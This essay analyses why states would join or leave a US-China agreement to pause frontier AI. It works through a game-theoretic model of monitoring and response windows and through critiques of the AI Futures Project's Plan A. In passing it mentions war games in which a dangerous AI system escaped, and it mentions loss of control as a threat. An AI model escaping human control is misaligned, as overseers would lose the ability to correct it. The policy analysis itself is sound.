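| Avoiding a shared disaster | The United States and China, then every state that could build frontier AI | Limits on training and perhaps research | Heavy, since one hidden project could win the race | A suspected secret project, or a leader who fears defeat more |
| Preventing accidental war | Armed rivals | Incident channels, advance notice, human control of weapons | Light for warnings, heavy for limits on weapons | One serious lie, or a crisis in which a government closes the channel |
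| Gaining an advantage | Rivals with opposite forecasts, or leaders acting together against outsiders | Limits on what others do better, with exemptions for oneself | Strict for others, loose for oneself | A forecast that proves wrong |
| Gaining access | Middle powers and suppliers on one side, a leading state on the other | Chips, models, money or markets in return for restraint or supplies | Moderate, mostly on whether each side delivers | A cutoff, or a good alternative supplier |
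| Winning support at home | Almost any government | A short text and a quick signing | Little, unless sceptical legislators demand more | A new government or a change in public mood |
| Reassuring rivals | A state about to pull far ahead, and those who fear it | Limits that the leading state cannot easily undo | Very heavy, and continuing after power has shifted | A successor who can remove the limits |

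The amount of checking depends mainly on how much a party could gain by cheating. Most agreements combine several motives, and the parties often have different ones.

### Removing one motive at a time

One way to find out which motives an agreement depends on is to imagine removing one, with everything else unchanged, and ask whether each party would stay. The answers are judgements, but they can be informative.

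If the US Defense Department had not hoped to use the time under the 1972 missile defence treaty to develop better defences, the Soviet Union would probably still have stayed in the treaty, because it would still have limited American defences. The State Department would have kept supporting it too, for the sake of a stable nuclear balance, but would have faced a hostile Pentagon. The United States decided to withdraw once many of those who wanted a military advantage thought the technology was ready, but the Soviet Union had collapsed by then, so the case for stability may have weakened too.

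The superpowers wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and this kept states in the 1968 nuclear treaty even if they did not share that motive. Without it, the superpowers would have had no reason to coerce the few states that were set on building a bomb. On Coe and Vaynman's account, some willing members would then have left as well, because their neighbours were arming.

If the US and Chinese leaders had no fear of accidental war, both could still take credit for the US-China incident channel, so they would probably keep it formally in place. But neither would have much reason to pay people to staff it.

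If America's partners in the San Francisco Declaration gave up hope of better access to American technology, the United States would still want their help in guarding it. Japan and Australia might stay because of their own worries about China, but Qatar and the United Arab Emirates would have less reason to.

An agreement is more likely to last when each party has more than one motive that would be enough on its own to keep it in. For a pause in AI development, one motive alone may not be enough, because a pause is expensive to verify and tempting to break.

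### A pause with a clock

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long such a pause could last. A leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving their models for 36 months while continuing safety research. If the follower secretly resumed while the leader stayed paused, it would need 12 months to catch up. At first, about 81% of its progress would come from ideas that spread from the leader, but that help would fade as the gap closed.

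Those 12 months are the leader's response window, the time it has to act after the follower secretly resumes development. The window shrinks during the pause even if nobody cheats, because both countries keep building data centres. In the example, their compute doubles every six months, so a secret project that starts later closes the same gap faster.

Each country's payoffs, before the cost of monitoring, are:

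| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race. The model by Roussel and colleagues also has outcomes in which states can pause without monitoring. Let *m* be the average number of times a month inspectors would discover a secret project, and *w* the response window in months. Monitoring must meet two conditions.

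- **It must deter cheating.** If inspectors discover the project in time, the rival resumes development and the cheat gets 1.0. Otherwise the cheat gets 3.2. The chance of escaping discovery is e^(−*mw*), so complying is at least as good as cheating when *mw* is at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383.
- **It must be worth paying for.** Monitoring costs each country 27*m*. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.0556.

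Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, which is 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Discoveries per month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window reaches the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. By month 24, enough monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost so much that both countries would rather race and receive a payoff of 1.0.

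Changing one assumption at a time moves the date:

| Assumption | Catch-up time needed (months) | Deal holds until month |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 | 10.9 |
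| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |

Matched safety research makes the pause itself safer, cutting the assumed risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. It does not slow a country that cheats, but it gives each country more to lose by cheating, so each is willing to pay more for monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, the deal holds until the planned restart is too close for a cheating country to catch up before it.

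### Why equal rivals need more monitoring

A follower that relies on the leader's ideas slows down as it gets closer, but one with plenty of its own compute does not. If the follower is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for in the original example. If monitoring cost half as much, a deal could at least begin.

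If the two states are also equally capable, one that cheats takes the lead on the first day. How long the other has to respond then depends on how large a lead would be decisive. Gan finds that a deal between equals never starts if a six-month lead is decisive, and holds until month 12.4 if a 12-month lead is needed.

Equality between powers may make a treaty's terms seem fairer, but it also leaves each side less time to discover a breach. Balanced powers therefore may not make the best treaty partners, although people commonly assume they do.

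### What the numbers leave out

The dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and on control of AI. The model is more useful for showing which changes shorten or lengthen a deal.

The cost of monitoring covers resources such as inspectors and equipment, but not the exposure of secrets that concerns Coe and Vaynman. Suppose we add to Gan's example a security loss of 0.5 for each country from opening up. The most that either would spend on monitoring falls from 1.5 to 1.0, the critical window rises to about 10.3 months, and the deal ends before month six. With a security loss of 0.65, the deal would not start.

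Deterrence in this model is also weaker than many governments would like. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would have a 68% chance of going undetected until it was too late. To cut that to 10% at the start of the pause, inspectors would need to make about 0.19 discoveries a month, more than three times what either country would pay for.

However, the example may exaggerate how much a state could gain by cheating, because it assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a decisive loss. In Gan's simulation, a leader that failed to respond for the full 36 months would still be the first to reach AI that surpasses top human experts, because it would move much faster once it restarted. If only that milestone mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

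The subtraction test shows that neither motive could support the deal alone. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperation, of which 0.9 comes from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from saving money on development. If pausing saved no money, the formulas would require a response window of about 27 months. If pausing saved money but left the risk of catastrophe at 40% whatever the countries did, the required window would be about 31 months. Both are longer than the 12 months at which the window starts.

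Greater fear of disaster gives a government more reason to sign an agreement, but it may make the government worse at enforcing one. Gan also models a case with much higher risks, in which the chance of catastrophe is 80% if the countries race from the start of the pause and 2.3% if both complete the pause. At first, a leader that discovered cheating would rather stay paused than join the race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. The threat becomes believable after about six months of safety research, and the deal can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

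### Plan A

The most detailed recent proposal for a deal between the United States and China is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group doubts that people can prevent superintelligence but thinks they can slow it down enough to prepare. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

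Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, explains the terms in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*:

- In 2029 both countries declare their AI chips, open their data centres to inspection and stop new training for about six months while they set up the checks.
- Development then continues, but without the rapid progress that could come from AI systems improving AI by themselves. It pauses again in the mid-2030s, at about the level of top human experts, until researchers know how to control something stronger.
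- Companies publish how they train their models. They keep the models' weights and customers' conversations private.
- The United States keeps its lead in compute, while companies in other countries can learn from its research.
- Each country regulates its own companies. If one country objects to what another allows, they bargain over it.
- Each side can destroy the other's new data centres. Chips might stop working without a regular code from the rival, or the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the other could seize the sites with less risk of a major war.

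The deal's last term, mutually assured compute destruction, addresses the same problem as Gan's clock. Kokotajlo says that a country one year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033, because it would have many more chips. If the deal collapsed, destroying the new chips would return both sides to roughly where they started.

### Why its authors think both powers could accept

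Kokotajlo gives three reasons for an agreement, similar to those in *The Manhattan Trap*: loss of control of AI, the risk that a race would provoke a war, and the concentration of power at home. He thinks any one of them might persuade a government. He argues that concentration of power should worry even a president who wanted to become a dictator, because the head of an AI company might seize power first.

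He does not think China would accept today. He says its leaders probably do not take loss of control very seriously and believe time is on their side. They might change their minds after more incidents, or if they conclude that the American lead in compute will keep them behind. He guesses that the United States would be more reluctant than China, because a country that is ahead is more likely to think things are going well.

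Kokotajlo and his co-authors do not expect Plan A to happen. 80,000 Hours reports that they give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports individual estimates of 3–15%. The gap may reflect a change of mind, since Lawfare mentions that Kokotajlo soon altered his estimate. Friedman also reports that they see about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Using the 5–20% range, that leaves roughly a 3–10% chance that governments adopt such a deal and keep it working for a decade. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even with Plan A, but considers every alternative worse.

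The group has also run about 100 war games. In the standard version, players often agreed to shut AI down, but usually only after a dangerous system had escaped. About ten games began with the United States and China already interested in something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. These ten games are weak evidence that governments would adopt the plan, because the organisers assumed the hardest step, which is getting both governments interested.

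### Plan A against the clock

The long pause in Plan A lasts five years. In Gan's example, a deal with the original monitoring cost fails after 18.9 months. Even at half that cost, the response window in a five-year pause would become too short after about three years. The comparison is rough because Gan's countries pause at an earlier stage of AI development, but it shows that Plan A would need strong safeguards.

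Publishing research would help. Outsiders could watch activity in the declared data centres almost as it happened, so a breach there would be hard to hide for long. But the same openness would let China catch up, and when rivals are more evenly matched, they have less time to respond.

Hidden data centres are a separate problem. Kokotajlo expects about 99% of the world's useful AI compute to be in large sites that governments can declare. A secret project would then have too little to overtake the public ones within a couple of years. He adds that if that little compute were enough to build superintelligence in two years, the large companies could do it in months, which would make an unregulated race even more frightening. This second point is a good reason to want a deal, but it doesn't make it easier to check whether states are complying.

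A reader discussing AI Futures Project's announcement argued that if both governments knew how to build superintelligence with very little compute, each could do so without the other noticing. An agreement not to build it would then last only if both feared the result enough to refrain on their own. Agreements with weaker checks therefore require a stronger and more widely shared fear of disaster.

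The threat to destroy compute also has to be believable. A government might let a breach pass because retaliation would wreck its own economy too. Kokotajlo accepts this and wants the damage to be severe enough that nobody destroys data centres over a tariff. He expects governments to take on that damage only to stop something worse. If the danger were serious but uncertain, a country could still breach the agreement and bet that the other would not retaliate.

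The deal would then have made matters worse in one respect. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares the stockpiled chips to fuel for a fire. Someone almost certain that a race would end in extinction has little to lose from the extra chips. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have kept progress slow, and the risk was only 10%, the extra chips could turn a manageable situation into a very dangerous one.

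Tom Davidson, who raised this problem, would rather let algorithms improve and stop countries from building more compute. If such a deal collapsed, countries would still need time to build data centres. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative, but prefers his own version because people can destroy chips but cannot uninvent an algorithm. Spare compute would also let developers use safer but less efficient methods.

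### A shared interest without a bargain

Friedman's main objection is that a common danger does not settle who gives up what. If China gets American algorithms and time to catch up, Washington may refuse. If the United States keeps a decisive advantage, Beijing will see the agreement as containment. Better inspections cannot help if no terms are acceptable to both.

A shared interest in avoiding a race can make a deal possible, but only if it outweighs the two sides' combined overconfidence about winning. Suppose control over the future of AI is worth 100, and Washington expects to get 70 from a race while Beijing expects 50. Their expectations add up to 120, which is 20 more than there is to divide. If each side also values the safety of avoiding a race at 5, Washington will accept a deal that gives it at least 65 and Beijing one that gives it at least 45. Those add up to 110, so no deal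 is possible. If each side values that safety at 15, they will accept 55 and 35, which add up to 90 and leave 10 to bargain over.

Kokotajlo treats the exact concessions as negotiable. If Washington considers the plan too generous, it can ask for more in return. This is sensible, but it assumes that acceptable terms exist, which Friedman doubts.

Friedman also thinks China might understand the danger and still prefer less capable AI under its own control to a system that exposed its research and weakened the Communist Party. He points out that Congress, the courts and private companies could obstruct an American president, and that Taiwan, the Netherlands and others would have their own demands. He favours starting with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that states can reverse. These steps would be easier to agree on but might be too slow if superintelligence is only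 a few years away.

### Who decides what is too dangerous

The LessWrong critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see each other's research but barely explains how they would decide what to forbid. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban such AI, but Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a mutual ban.

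The critic replies that international agreements are supposed to narrow such contests of strength. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a procedure for settling disputes. Two governments that could cripple each other's economies would want to know how to resolve a disagreement without doing so, and the critic compares having no such procedure to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The procedure may be missing because any tie-breaking rule that suited Washington would tend to displease Beijing.

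One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better procedure. The author argued that openness and the threat of compute destruction would improve on the present situation even without one.

That answer makes a persuasive case that the world would be better off, but a weaker one that governments would sign. The critic replied that leaders would be trading a vague risk from AI for a definite vulnerability to their main rival. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than its rival's did, China might gain by destroying both sides' data centres. Experts might also disagree for months about whether an AI project had become dangerous, whereas radar can show that a nuclear missile is on its way.

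The critic also doubted that China would think it needed a deal, because it was perhaps eight months behind in AI but ahead in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else. The author conceded that if China caught up, or did not think a gap of a few months mattered, it would have less reason to sign and the United States would have more.

### Linked issues and side payments

Different motives can help negotiators when each side cares most about something different. Issue linkage means combining several subjects in one deal, so that each side accepts a loss on one in return for a gain on another. Kokotajlo describes an exchange of this kind in Plan A. In illustrative numbers:

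| Term | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| American companies publish their research methods | −4 | +6 |
| The United States keeps its lead in compute | +6 | −4 |
| Both terms together | +2 | +2 |

Neither term would work alone, because one country would lose by it, but the package benefits both. However, the United States could not take back what it had given, just as it could not in a trade of chips for safety promises. Publishing in stages would reduce that risk.

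A side payment is a benefit that one party gives another to win its consent. Mongolia has almost no AI industry, so Kokotajlo suggests that it might host American data centres in return for money, part ownership or the ability to see what happens inside them. Friedman objects that this treats Mongolia and Canada as convenient pieces of land. A government might well want the money but not want to become a target in a conflict between the United States and China.

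Even a small payment could also prolong a deal between the main rivals considerably, provided that it stops as soon as either side cheats. In one version of Gan's example, the leader would get 55% of the control in a race instead of half. The follower then gains less from cooperating, and the deal ends at month 10.8 instead of 18.9. If the leader paid the follower 0.06 as long as both complied, which is about 4% of what the leader gains from cooperation, the same formulas imply that the deal would last until about month 15.

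When several subjects are linked in one bargain, a dispute over one can undo agreement on the others. If the incident channel were part of a bargain over chips, a dispute about chips might close it during a crisis. Measures that both sides want anyway are therefore safer in separate agreements.

### When each side suspects the other's reasons

Mixed motives can also make an honest offer look like a trick. Suppose that, compared with no pause, a pause would leave China 4 units better off if the United States mainly feared a disaster, but 8 units worse off if the United States wanted to lock in its lead and leave the agreement once it was further ahead. China should accept only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the fear is genuine. Any term that favours the United States makes that harder to believe. A guaranteed American lead in compute, for example, might persuade the Senate to support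 the agreement but lead China to reject it.

Policies that serve one motive can obstruct another. American export controls have led to smuggling, and Kokotajlo warns that even the Chinese government may not know where all the smuggled chips are. If China later wanted a pause, it could not prove that it had declared all its chips, and the United States might mistake its ignorance for deceit. He therefore favors either enforcing the controls properly or repealing them.

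The scenario begins with an international deal, but he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same. He suggests, for example, limiting companies to using about 20% of their compute for research and training, instead of roughly half. China would have more reason to believe that American fears are sincere if Washington had already restricted its own companies because of them, and many American voters want stricter rules whatever China does.

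Kokotajlo expects that if the United States slowed down first, China would gain only a little ground, since much of its progress copies American work. In Gan's model, which partly supports him, a leader can stay ahead while spending less than 1% of its compute on research if the follower relies on the leader's ideas as heavily as Gan's example assumes, though the gap still narrows. Slowing down first might make China more willing to trust a deal, but the narrower gap could leave both countries less time to react if that trust proved mistaken.
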